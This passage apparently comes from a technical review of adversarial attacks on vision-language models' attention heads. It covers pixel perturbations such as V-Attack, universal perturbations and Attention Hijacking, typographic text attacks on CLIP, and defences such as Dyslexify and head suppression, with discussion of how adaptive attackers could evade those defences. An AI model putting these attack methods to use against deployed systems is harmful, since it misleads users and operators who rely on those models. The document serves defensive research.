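For InstructBLIP, attacking values and attention together gained only a tenth of a point over attacking values alone. Attention mattered far more for LLaVA-1.5. This difference may come from the layers attacked rather than from different weaknesses in the two models' heads, because the attack covered only the first layer of LLaVA's encoder but the first 24 layers of the other two models' encoders. In the first layer, a value vector comes almost directly from the pixels of its own patch, so the simplest way to shrink it is to erase what the patch shows. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues saw this happen. The regions looked blurred, and LLaVA often named a related object instead.

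The main runs also set no limit on how much each pixel could change. With changes limited to 20/255, the combined attack left the object detectable in 30.8% of images for BLIP-2 and 39.6% for InstructBLIP, so the much lower figures in the table depend partly on larger changes to the image. It is also hard to judge how well the attack preserved the rest of the picture, since the hidden region covered over 60% of the image on average.

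The attack became much weaker when its objective covered 32 layers instead of 24, and BLIP-2 then detected the object in 65.4% of images. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that tokens in the deepest layers no longer correspond to particular patches, so acting on a region's tokens stops making sense there. They base this on attention maps in which tokens attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours until about layer 24. Those maps are averages over heads and images, so some heads may have mixed distant patches much earlier.

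In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison. (They are not the group that fitted regressions to LLaVA's heads.) They looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that disrupts the model when added to any image. At a budget of 16/255, they optimised separate patterns to change the attention weights, queries, keys or values as much as possible in the early, middle, late or all layers of the image encoder. An attack succeeded if the model's new description of the main object differed enough in meaning from the original. The table gives success rates in per cent for the middle layers.

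| Target chosen by Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 88.3 | 67.5 | 80.2 |
| Queries | 35.8 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| Keys | 48.0 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Values | 93.6 | 93.7 | 96.0 |

Attacking values worked best on all three models. Attacking queries, which affect a head only through its routing, trailed by just 1.4 points on InstructBLIP and 3.9 on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, attacking the attention weights directly came within about five points of attacking values. These results suggest that a head's routing is vulnerable as well as its content.

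The layers targeted often mattered more than the component targeted. For LLaVA-1.5, attacks on the values had a success rate of 93.6% in the middle layers, 65.5% in the early ones and 36.2% in the late ones. Targeting the values in all layers at once gave only 21.8%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the encoder's weakness is concentrated in the middle layers and that a broader objective dilutes the attack. That is a reasonable reading of their experiment, but it doesn't hold in general, because Attention-Fool worked well with an objective spread over every layer.

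The attack on values reduced LLaVA-1.5's score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, from 80.0 to 0.3, while the best universal attack on the encoder's final output only reduced it to 69.6. The two attacks were almost equally effective on Qwen2.5-VL, where the attack on values reduced the score from 78.8 to 42.8 and the attack on the output reduced it to 45.7. Success rates for descriptions need a baseline because two answers to the same clean image can differ enough to count as a success. In the main experiments, this happened 9.4% of the time for LLaVA-1.5 and 20.4% for Qwen2.5-VL under the strictest similarity threshold.

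### Replacing one object with another

The attacks so far mostly make a model's answer wrong or hide something from the model. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses value vectors to make a targeted change, such as getting a model to describe a dog as a cat without changing the rest of the description. It is a transfer attack built on public CLIP models.

Nie and colleagues argue that the usual target, the encoder's final patch vectors, is too imprecise for this purpose. By the last layer, each patch vector contains much information about the whole image. The value vectors in the last attention block retain more information specific to their own patch. In one example image, the highest similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for value vectors and 0.22 for patch vectors.

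The attack first applies an extra round of attention to the value vectors, to strengthen what they have in common. It then finds the tokens whose value vectors best match the source word, "dog", and changes the image so that those vectors become less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat". The value vectors of all the heads are joined end to end, so the attack selects places in the image but not heads.

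Nie and colleagues tested V-Attack on 300 COCO images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. GPT-4o scored each result as 1 for a successful replacement, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the attacks succeeded fully or that all of them succeeded partially. Across LLaVA, InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o, V-Attack averaged 0.567 for captions and 0.560 for answers to questions, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier method. The gain was 26% on captions and 36% on questions, and the second figure matches the average improvement claimed in the abstract.

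Nie and colleagues also tested the attack on several commercial models from 2025. Caption scores were 0.534 for GPT-5, 0.453 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.263 for Claude 4. An attacker can sometimes change which object a model reports without access to its weights, but it is unclear from these scores whether the attack affected the same components in these models as in the CLIP models.

The advantage over patch vectors seems real, since a control attack that differed only in using patch vectors did worse on every model tested. Choosing the right tokens also contributed a lot. Without that step, the score on questions for DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

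### Whether these attacks choose their heads

All five attacks change what heads do, but they treat the heads of a layer more or less as a group.

| Attack | What the objective changes | How it combines heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-Fool (Lovisotto and colleagues) | Scores before the softmax | Smooth maximum over all heads and layers; hard maximum over the heads of one layer for DETR |
| VIP (Brachemi Meftah and colleagues) | Attention weights and value lengths | Sum over all heads in the targeted layers |
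| Attention attack (Silva and colleagues) | Attention weights | Sum over all heads in the last layer |
| V-Attack (Nie and colleagues) | Values | Joins all heads in the last layer |
| Universal attack (Kim and colleagues) | Attention weights, queries, keys or values | Takes whole layers, with no selection of heads |

Attention-Fool comes closest to a test of single heads. Lovisotto and colleagues defined an objective, J, for one head but did not run the attack on a fixed head, since fooling one might not be enough and they could not tell in advance which was most vulnerable. They combined the heads with a smooth maximum, which gives the most weight to the heads that the attack has already moved furthest but still gives some to the rest. They compared this with an average, which weights all heads equally, and with a hard maximum, which at each step uses only the head with the highest J.

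On ViT-B, the smooth maximum and the average both left 0.1% of images correctly classified, while the hard maximum, applied across heads and layers, left 45.5%. The standard attack with no attention objective left 3.1%, so targeting one head at a time was much less effective than ignoring attention. This is evidence against the idea that capturing any one head is enough, but it isn't decisive. The hard maximum picks the head that is easiest to capture, which may not be one that the classification depends on, and it can switch heads at the next step. On DETR, however, a hard maximum over the heads of the first transformer layer worked better than the smooth one, lowering the detection score from 54.41 to 2.05.

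The effects also spread well beyond the components the attacks targeted. Silva and colleagues' attention objective leaves out the class token, yet at 8/255 it reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to about 1%. The altered patches must have affected the class token through earlier layers, or through the keys and values it uses in the last one. Kim and colleagues optimised their pattern on middle-layer values and found that value vectors in a much later layer of CLIP had become nearly the same for every image. Attention in the language decoder also became blurred, even between words of the text, which the attack had not touched.

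An attacker can therefore change both routing and content through the pixels, which supports part of the second claim. There is much weaker evidence that the attacker can choose which head to change. A direct test would take one head with a known role, such as the CLIP head whose descriptions all referred to photos of letters, optimise an image against that head alone, and measure how much every other head changed.

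## Heads that read text in images

Typographic attacks, such as the "goose" sticker in the worked example, are better than invisible noise for testing whether specific heads are vulnerable, because a researcher knows which patches contain the misleading text and can check which heads attend to them. CLIP also seems to have heads that respond to text, such as the letter-focused head that Gandelsman and colleagues described.

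Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, added wrong labels to images from ten standard classification datasets, which lowered a small CLIP model's average accuracy from 61.55% to 34.59%. They also assembled RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images of objects with misleading labels, covering 100 categories. Researchers often use it alongside Disentangling (under 200 images) and PAINT (110 images), two smaller sets of photographs with sticky notes.

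In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness to CLIP's training data, where captions often repeat words visible in the picture. They found that larger CLIP encoders were more vulnerable to text, probably because they read better. Because a sticker can also cause an error by covering part of the object, they masked the same region and counted only the images that the model still classified correctly.

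### Where the text enters

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced information about written words through the layers of five CLIP models. They made a dataset, ImageNet-100-typo, by writing a wrong category name at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word.

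The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and ended above 99% accuracy in all five models. Both probes tended to improve after attention blocks and get worse after feed-forward networks, so Hufe and colleagues searched the attention heads for the source of the text information.

They gave each head a score for how much of its attention goes to text. For one image, the score is

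(class token's attention to text patches) / (class token's attention to all patches)

and they added this up over 10,000 photographs with words written at the bottom. The class token's attention to itself doesn't count. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on text patches, 0.1 on other patches and 0.6 on the class token, it scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the layers. The word probe only began to improve quickly after those layers.

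### Removing the heads

Because a high score shows only a correlation, Hufe and colleagues then tested the heads by ablation. They removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, and put a head back if removing it didn't raise accuracy on ImageNet-100-typo. They stopped when the next removal would have lowered accuracy on clean images by a full percentage point, or after too many removals in a row had failed to help. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left its contribution to the patch tokens unchanged.

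The search removed 8 heads from the smallest model and between 24 and 29 from each of the others. Hufe and colleagues report that the largest share removed was 10.1%, or 29 of 288 heads, in the large Vision Transformer. A total of 288 implies 12 heads per layer, but the model has 16, so the share is probably closer to 7.6% (29 of 384).

Accuracy on ImageNet-100-typo rose by between 16.74 and 22.06 points, depending on the model. No model lost more than 0.66 points on clean ImageNet-100, and the smallest model gained 0.64. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.74 points, for the large model on photographs of aircraft. Accuracy also rose by about 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, which uses real stickers, even though the search for the heads had used only digitally added words.

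Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. They wrote misleading labels on the medical images and chose the heads using one of the four datasets, ISIC2019. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean image | With misleading text | With text, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80 | 55.19 | 70.92 |
| Melanoma | 84.10 | 62.10 | 81.40 |
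| BCN20k | 31.99 | 19.65 | 26.46 |
| HAM10k | 35.66 | 19.48 | 24.42 |

Removing the heads recovered most of the loss on the Melanoma dataset but less than a third of it on HAM10k. Clean accuracy fell by 0.33 points on ISIC2019 and rose on the other three.

### How much of the attack passes through these heads

Hufe and colleagues also tested a cruder defence, in which they ran a text detector on each attacked image and blurred whatever it found, leaving the model unchanged. Blurring worked better than removing heads at every model size. For the second-largest model, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 83.24% without text and 46.70% with it. Removing the heads raised accuracy to 68.76%, and blurring the words raised it to 79.56%.

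The attack therefore lowered this model's score by about 36.5 points, and removing the selected heads recovered 22 of them, or 60%. In the other four models, removing the selected heads recovered between 72% and 73% of the loss. Some of the remaining loss comes from the letters covering the object. Blurring doesn't uncover the object either, so the further 11 points it recovered in the second-largest model must have been lost because the text still influenced the answer after the selected heads were removed. The text's influence may have passed through heads that the search left in place, or through patch tokens that later heads used.

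Hufe and colleagues note that blurring adds work for every image, whereas head removal is a single change to the model. That is a practical advantage, but blurring was the better defence on this benchmark for operators who can run a text detector.

### Turning the heads down

Removing a head deletes everything that it adds to the class token. To test whether the attention to patches is what matters, Hufe and colleagues left the selected heads in place and changed only their routing. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the weights still added up to one:

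new weights = [α, (1 − α) × old patch weights / sum of old patch weights]

Suppose the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to a patch with text and 0.2 to a patch of fur. Setting α to 0.6 changes these weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At α = 1 the head copies nothing from the patches, while at α = 0 it copies only from them.

Raising α made typographic attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. (The caption of the figure illustrating this reverses the direction, but the equation and the main text agree with each other.) The result shows that the harmful information comes from the patches through these heads, and that its effect can be adjusted gradually. It doesn't show that attention to text alone causes the error, because the ratio between the text patch and the fur patch never changes.

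In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head attends mostly to the class token when an image has no text and shifts towards the patches when text appears. Its total attention to the patches separated attacked images from clean ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the "clean" photographs with high patch attention contained watermarks or copyright tags.

### A defence that leaves the heads alone

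Azuma and Matsui's defence, Defense-Prefix, changes the caption instead of the image encoder. It inserts one learned vector before the category name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a", then the learned vector, then "dog". They trained the vector on pairs of clean and attacked images with the loss

L = L₀ + 3L₁

L₀ is small when the new captions lead CLIP to the right object despite the misleading text. L₁ is small when the new captions and the ordinary ones give similar answers on clean images. CLIP's weights stay fixed. In tests, accuracy on real typographic attacks rose from 46.82% to 64.52%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.64 points.

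Hufe and colleagues compared the two defences on the large model. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.40 | 62.20 | 71.00 |
| Disentangling | 50.56 | 82.78 | 60.56 |
| PAINT | 61.81 | 71.82 | 76.36 |

Head removal did better on two of the three datasets, but Defense-Prefix scored 22 points higher on Disentangling. Defense-Prefix doesn't change the output of any head in the image encoder, so the image vector still contains the written word. The vector must also contain enough information to identify the object with a different caption. The attack can therefore also be stopped without changing the text-reading heads.

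### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images, and its score measures where a head attends but not what it copies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. Their method starts by breaking each head's output into simpler parts.

The method uses a sparse dictionary, a small network that describes a vector using a few entries from a long list. Each head in the last 20% of the layers gets its own encoder, with 16 entries for each number in the head's output, so a head with 64 output numbers gets 1,024 entries. A shared decoder uses the few active entries to predict what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream. Training uses ordinary unlabeled images. Because each entry belongs to a single head, we can learn something about a head from what activates its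 entries.

Liu and colleagues then compute two scores for each head. One, the Clarity Score, is the average pairwise cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate an entry most strongly. An entry for Siamese cats scores high because its images are alike, while an entry for printed text scores low because its images might include a camera box, a book cover and a street sign. A head counts as text-reading if its average Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

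The other score, text attribution, uses images to which the researchers have added words in a known place. For each entry, token j receives the credit

aⱼ(gⱼ − Σ aₖgₖ)

where aⱼ is the class token's attention to token j and gⱼ is how well that token's value vector matches the entry. This is the rate at which the entry's activation would change if the head's attention score for the token rose slightly. Take a head that gives 0.9 of its attention to a text patch with g = 0 and 0.1 to a patch of fur with g = 5. The weighted average is 0.5, so the text patch's credit is 0.9 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.45 and the fur's is 0.1 × (5 − 0.5) = 0.45. Dyslexify would give this head a text score of 0.9, even though it is copying fur. The attribution score drops negative credit and compares the average credit of text patches with that of the other patches, which here gives the head a text score of zero.

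Liu and colleagues tested the intervention from Dyslexify with α = 1, so that the class token attends only to itself in the selected heads. They used five CLIP models and added a new dataset, ImageNet-100-Text-D, in which an image editor drew the misleading words as neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and so on. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models. "Gated" methods suppress a selected head only on some images.

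| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
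| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Suppressing the heads with low Clarity Scores raised accuracy most on Disentangling, from 45.6% to 82.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. But the dataset is small, and the gain for a single model typically has a margin of error of about seven points. The Clarity Score's lead over Dyslexify also depends on whose figures one uses. Liu and colleagues got 63.7% when they reran Dyslexify on Disentangling, which gives a lead of about 19 points. Hufe and colleagues reported an average of 70.7% from a somewhat different test, which would reduce the lead to about 12 points.

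Liu and colleagues measured how much each head mattered by suppressing heads one at a time, and compared several rankings of the heads with the results. A ranking by gradients alone matched the measured effects slightly better than their text attribution score, which uses dictionaries, on both models they checked. The Clarity Score, however, did better with separate dictionaries. On the smallest model, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.71 with separate dictionaries and 0.49 with one dictionary for all the heads. On a larger model it was only 0.40, so the score is a rough guide there.

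### Suppressing a head only when it fires strongly

Most pictures contain no misleading text, and suppressing heads on those pictures can only do harm. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the length of the vector that each selected head adds to the class token. They record its mean μ and standard deviation σ on images without text, and suppress the head on a new image only if

(length − μ) / σ > θ

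If a head's contribution has a usual length of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold θ is 1, the head stays on unless its contribution is longer than 2.5. The threshold was chosen for each model using a set of attacked images, so this step needs some labelled examples.

Gating helped most on the largest model, where suppressing low-Clarity-Score heads on every image had lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points in one evaluation and 3.3 in another. Gating reduced both losses to 0.4. The abstract's claim that the method lowers accuracy by at most 1% is therefore true of the average over models but not of every model. Gating also weakened the protection somewhat, lowering the average on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

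### Whether other heads would do as well

Suppressing any group of late heads might work as well as suppressing the selected ones, and neither Dyslexify's gains nor the averages in the table rule this out. To test this, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each model, using the same method and the same number of heads as in the set chosen by Clarity Score. The table gives the change in accuracy on attacked images, in percentage points.

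| Model | Selected heads | Average random set | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat all 20 random sets on every model. The margin on the largest model was only 0.2 points, but getting the same result on five models is fairly strong evidence. Random sets also reduced clean accuracy much more, by 4 to 12 points on average. CLIP therefore has a head-specific vulnerability to typographic attacks, by the definition given earlier.

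Some random sets did surprisingly well, perhaps because they included text-reading heads, which are common in the late layers Liu and colleagues sampled.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) masked CLIP's heads one at a time on several kinds of difficult image. They called a head critical if masking it changed accuracy by more than 15%, but they do not state in the text whether accuracy rose or fell. A rise on objects labelled with a misleading word would mean that the head was carrying that word, while a fall would mean that the model needed the head to recognise the object. They link certain heads to text and to wrong predictions, which suggests a rise, but the result is too ambiguous to add much to the evidence from Liu and colleagues.

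They found no consistent pattern of heads for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong, or for generated images designed to confuse a classifier with unusual scenes. BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2, two other families of vision-language models, showed no strong dependence on particular heads for any kind of image, including those with misleading text. Dependence on a few heads may therefore be specific to text attacks on CLIP and closely related models.

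Jia and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes. These versions had an accuracy of 31.6% on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP. The training evidently does not protect against written words in images, which is some evidence that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

### Text that reaches the answer another way

Dyslexify protects only the class token, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that text can still reach models such as LLaVA through the patch tokens. These tokens contain the letters from the start, so no attention head has to move them there.

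Liu and colleagues tried a broader intervention on the image encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, three families of open models that write answers. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero for every token, then asked 3,166 multiple-choice questions about images with and without misleading text. Gemma 3 12B answered 94.8% correctly without the text and 50.7% with the easiest of three levels of attack. Suppressing the selected heads raised the lower score to 51.7%, and suppressing the same number of random heads from the same layers raised it to 51.8%. Suppressing the selected heads worked better than suppressing random ones only on the hardest level, by less than a percentage point.

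The other two families gave mixed results. Accuracy on the easiest level rose from 74.2% to 76.3% for Qwen3-VL 8B and did not change for InternVL3.5 8B. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the choice of heads matters in models of this kind. The method that worked so well for CLIP thus recovers almost none of the lost accuracy in a model that writes answers, even when it is also applied to the patch tokens.

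One likely reason is that the language decoder has its own heads for reading. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes heads that consistently attend to the relevant words in a picture while the model writes its answer. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that ablating the 10% of heads that read text most strongly in Qwen3-VL destroyed the model's performance on a reading task.

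Heads that read text can also attend to objects. Two of the strongest reading heads attended to the subtitle in a cartoon frame when the model was asked for a transcription, and to the mouse when it was asked about the animal in the picture. Removing such heads to stop typographic attacks could therefore also damage the model's ability to identify objects.

Even in CLIP, the defence directly reduces the model's ability to read. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on a benchmark in which the model picks the word in an image from a list. With the shorter lists, accuracy fell by 12 to 31 percentage points, and the smallest model dropped from about 56% to 25%. They recommend the altered models only where being misled by text is a greater danger than failing to read it. An X-ray classifier might meet that condition, but a model that reads road signs or invoices would not.

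### Attackers who know about the defence

None of these tests used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the model with its text-reading heads suppressed. Hufe and colleagues say they left this out because typographic attacks are inherently non-differentiable, so an attacker cannot optimise them directly against the defence.

An attacker can find effective text by trying candidates and comparing the results, even though it's impossible to take a gradient with respect to the choice between words such as "goose" and "pot". Qraitem and colleagues built such an attack using only the model's answers. They collected about 87,000 pieces of text and graphics from a public dataset of web images, pasted candidates onto as few as ten pictures per category, and kept those that most often produced the wrong answer they wanted. They then tried the best candidates in different positions and found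 that the top edge of the image usually worked best.

The search found attacks that a person might not think of. For the category "senior", successful text included the misspelling "senors" and the word "retirement". Success rates reached about 90%, and some combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. The search doesn't require gradients, so a researcher could run it on a model with suppressed heads.

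Other work also suggests that such a search could vary many features of the text. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) recommends choosing the misleading word by its similarity to the picture. *SceneTAP* (2024) has a language model plan the words, their position and their appearance for each image and question. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), moving the same text to a different place changed the success rate against the largest LLaVA-1.6 model from 35% to 69%. With 8-point letters instead of 20-point ones, the success rate was 2%.

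The appearance of text is also partly differentiable. *Differentiable Variable Fonts* (2025) presents a way to compute gradients for the parameters that control the shapes of a font's letters. It is a graphics method, not an attack, but an attacker could combine it with a search over words. Hufe and colleagues themselves warn that someone might design inputs to increase the selected heads' attention to the patches. Their objection to adaptive testing therefore explains why projected gradient descent does not apply directly, but it does not rule out such tests.

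Changing the wording alone may not be enough to get past the defence. Liu and colleagues found that scrambled letters and real words gave similar rankings of heads, with a correlation of 0.98 on the smallest model and 0.79 on a larger one. The heads seem to respond to how text looks, regardless of its meaning. However, *QuISE* (2026) reports that, in two models that write answers, changing the meaning of the inserted text weakened attacks more than changing its appearance. These findings are compatible if the heads pass on any text they detect and later processing depends on what it means.

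A more promising attack would use text that the selected heads do not recognise. Liu and colleagues name handwriting, extreme warping and very low contrast as plausible choices, along with attacks that work through heads just outside the selected group. An attack on their gated version could also use text that keeps each head's contribution slightly below the threshold, so that the head stays switched on, but they tested none of these attacks.

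An attacker could also use graphics that contain no text. Qraitem and colleagues found that these can mislead CLIP, although less often than text does. For instance, brown logos pushed it towards "brown hair", and red-and-white designs pushed it towards "Japan". If these graphics still worked after a defender suppressed the text-reading heads, that would be good evidence that they act through other parts of the model.

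## Heads that balance the image against the question

A vision-language model that writes answers combines the image with the user's question in its language decoder. Most of the attention attacks described so far act on the image encoder, whose heads usually don't receive the question. An attacker who targets the decoder's heads can try to make the question matter less, so that an altered image produces the same answer whatever the user asks.

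### How a head divides its attention

When the model chooses the next word of an answer, a single softmax in each decoder head covers the image tokens, the question and the words already written. A head can therefore only attend more to the image by attending less to text. With attention weights a and value vectors v, one can split its output into two parts:

head output = Σ aᵢvᵢ (over image tokens) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (over text tokens)

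*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) uses the same split to find heads whose image and text parts conflict, and weakens those heads to reduce hallucinations.

Some heads seem to influence whether a model answers from the image or the text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either the image or the caption. In Qwen2.5-VL, they multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors from −10 to 10. Strengthening head 14 of layer 11 made the model better at reporting whichever source it was asked about. Strengthening head 26 of layer 19 pushed it towards the image regardless of the question, and strengthening head 26 of layer 13 pushed it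 towards the caption. Changing a single head can therefore affect which source the model reports, but an attacker who can only change pixels may not be able to amplify a head's output tenfold.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removed heads instead. They showed five models 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object in the picture was or what colour it usually is. The models were good at reporting the colour in the picture. When asked about the usual colour, they often still gave the colour in the picture, and their accuracy on this question was between 17.7% and 55.7%.

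Lietzow and colleagues then took the pictures on which each model had answered both questions correctly and set the outputs of 2.5% to 4.8% of its heads to zero. The answer about the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases, while the answer about the picture changed in at most 7.5%. These models therefore seem to report what the picture shows by default, and they need a few heads, concentrated in the second half of the network, to answer a question about something else. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also attributes the outcome of such conflicts to a small group of heads in the upper layers.

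The evidence from the strawberry test is fairly narrow. It covers only colours, and LLaVA-NeXT's results come from just the 21.7% of recoloured pictures for which it gave the right usual colour. The heads also work differently in different models. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they move attention between image and text depending on the question. In PaliGemma, the question mainly changes the information in the tokens that the heads attend to, so an attack that acts only on attention weights might work less well.

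### One image for every question

Someone who posts an altered picture online can't choose what users will ask about it. Projected gradient descent usually optimises the picture for one question, and the result often fails with another. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) uses the term "cross-prompt transferability" for an altered image's ability to keep working when the question changes. Optimising over several questions at once improves it, but the gains level off quickly as the attacker adds more. The paper's attack, CroPA, also adjusts the questions during optimisation to counteract the altered image, so the image has to work against a wider range of questions.

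*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) attributes the failures to the original content that remains in the image. If the attacker has altered a photograph of a dog, for example, the decoder may still give words about dogs a higher probability than the attacker's target words.

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how an attack changes the decoder's attention. They used projected gradient descent to make InternVL-2.5-8B, an open model, give a fixed reply such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" to a harmless question about a picture. During the attack, a few heads in the middle layers attended more to the image and less to the text. Most heads barely changed and still attended more to the text than to the image.

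They then paired the altered image with new questions. The few heads kept attending to the image when the model still gave the attacker's reply, but not when it answered normally.

This is only a correlation, and the loss of focus could result from the failure rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues measured attention from the first eight tokens of the model's output. When the attack failed, the model wrote a different sentence, and heads may attend differently because the words are different. Kadir and Sonntag's lists of "visual heads" changed for a similar reason when they measured attention from other words. The main comparison is also small, with plots from one layer and two new questions.

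### Rewarding attention to the image

A better test is to force the pattern and see whether the attack carries over more often. Wang and colleagues did this by adding penalties to the attack's objective. For each selected head and each token of the attacker's reply, they divide the average attention to an image token by the average attention to a question token. If the ratio is below 1.5, the penalty is the square of the shortfall, so it is 1 for a ratio of 0.5 and 0.01 for a ratio of 1.4. The attack minimises these penalties together with the usual loss for the attacker's reply.

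A ratio of 1.5 sounds modest, but it is demanding because there are usually far more image tokens than question tokens. Suppose the picture has 576 tokens and the question has 20, and a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the picture, 0.5 to the question and 0.2 to earlier words of the answer. The ratio is

(0.3 / 576) / (0.5 / 20) = 0.02

If the answer's share stays at 0.2, the ratio reaches 1.5 only when the picture's share is 0.782 and the question's share is 0.018. By then, the question has lost 96% of its weight in that head.

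Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 images with five target replies and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tried each altered image with the original question, five rewordings of it and five unrelated questions taken from other images. An attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the target reply exactly. The table gives success rates, where 1 means every attempt succeeded.

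| Model | Plain attack, original question | Plain attack, unrelated questions | Attention Hijacking, original question | Attention Hijacking, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.692 | 0.238 | 0.980 | 0.674 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0.928 | 0.035 | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.268 | 0.016 | 0.880 | 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.964 | 0.296 | 0.980 | 0.645 |

The comparison is clearest on InternVL-2.5, where the plain attack nearly always worked with the original question and almost never with an unrelated one, while Attention Hijacking worked about equally well with both. On Qwen2.5-VL, the plain attack often failed even with the question it was optimised for, so some of Attention Hijacking's advantage there comes from better optimisation.

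The full attack also differs from the plain one in how it takes its steps and in using several versions of the question. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time on InternVL-2.5. Without the attention term, the success rate on unrelated questions fell from 0.996 to 0.140. Removing either of the other components lowered it less, to 0.747 at worst. The attention term mattered much less for rewordings of the original question, where the success rate was still 0.907 without it.

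The attention term helps, but sending attention to the image isn't enough by itself. In another version, the objective pushed each head to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens and give none to the text. Success on unrelated questions was only 0.200. Success on reworded questions was 0.706, which is worse than with no attention term. Wang and colleagues still treat this version as further confirmation that moving attention is the key factor, because it beat the plain attack on unrelated questions. It may have done badly because heads need to be able to attend to some patches more than others, or because an even spread was too hard to achieve while also producing the attacker's reply.

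They also give a mathematical argument for why less attention to the question should help. Take the score of the attacker's next word minus the score of its closest rival. Under a local approximation, they find that

change in this lead when the question changes ≤ C × (total attention to the question)

where C is a constant. If the heads hardly attend to the question, changing it should make little difference. But the argument leaves out indirect routes. Earlier words of the answer can carry information about the question, and a head that attends to those words receives the information without attending to the question itself.

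The attack also has practical limits. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to pictures, reduced its success on unrelated questions from 0.996 to 0.620 on InternVL-2.5. Images optimised on InternVL-2.5 transferred poorly to the other three models, as did images from the plain attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attention pattern built for one model may not carry over to another with a different encoder, decoder and arrangement of heads.

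### Whether a few heads are enough

Only a few heads shifted in the plain attack, but Attention Hijacking's objective covers many more. By default, it applies to a random 40% of the decoder's heads, with the same head indices in every layer. Its success therefore doesn't show that a few heads are enough.

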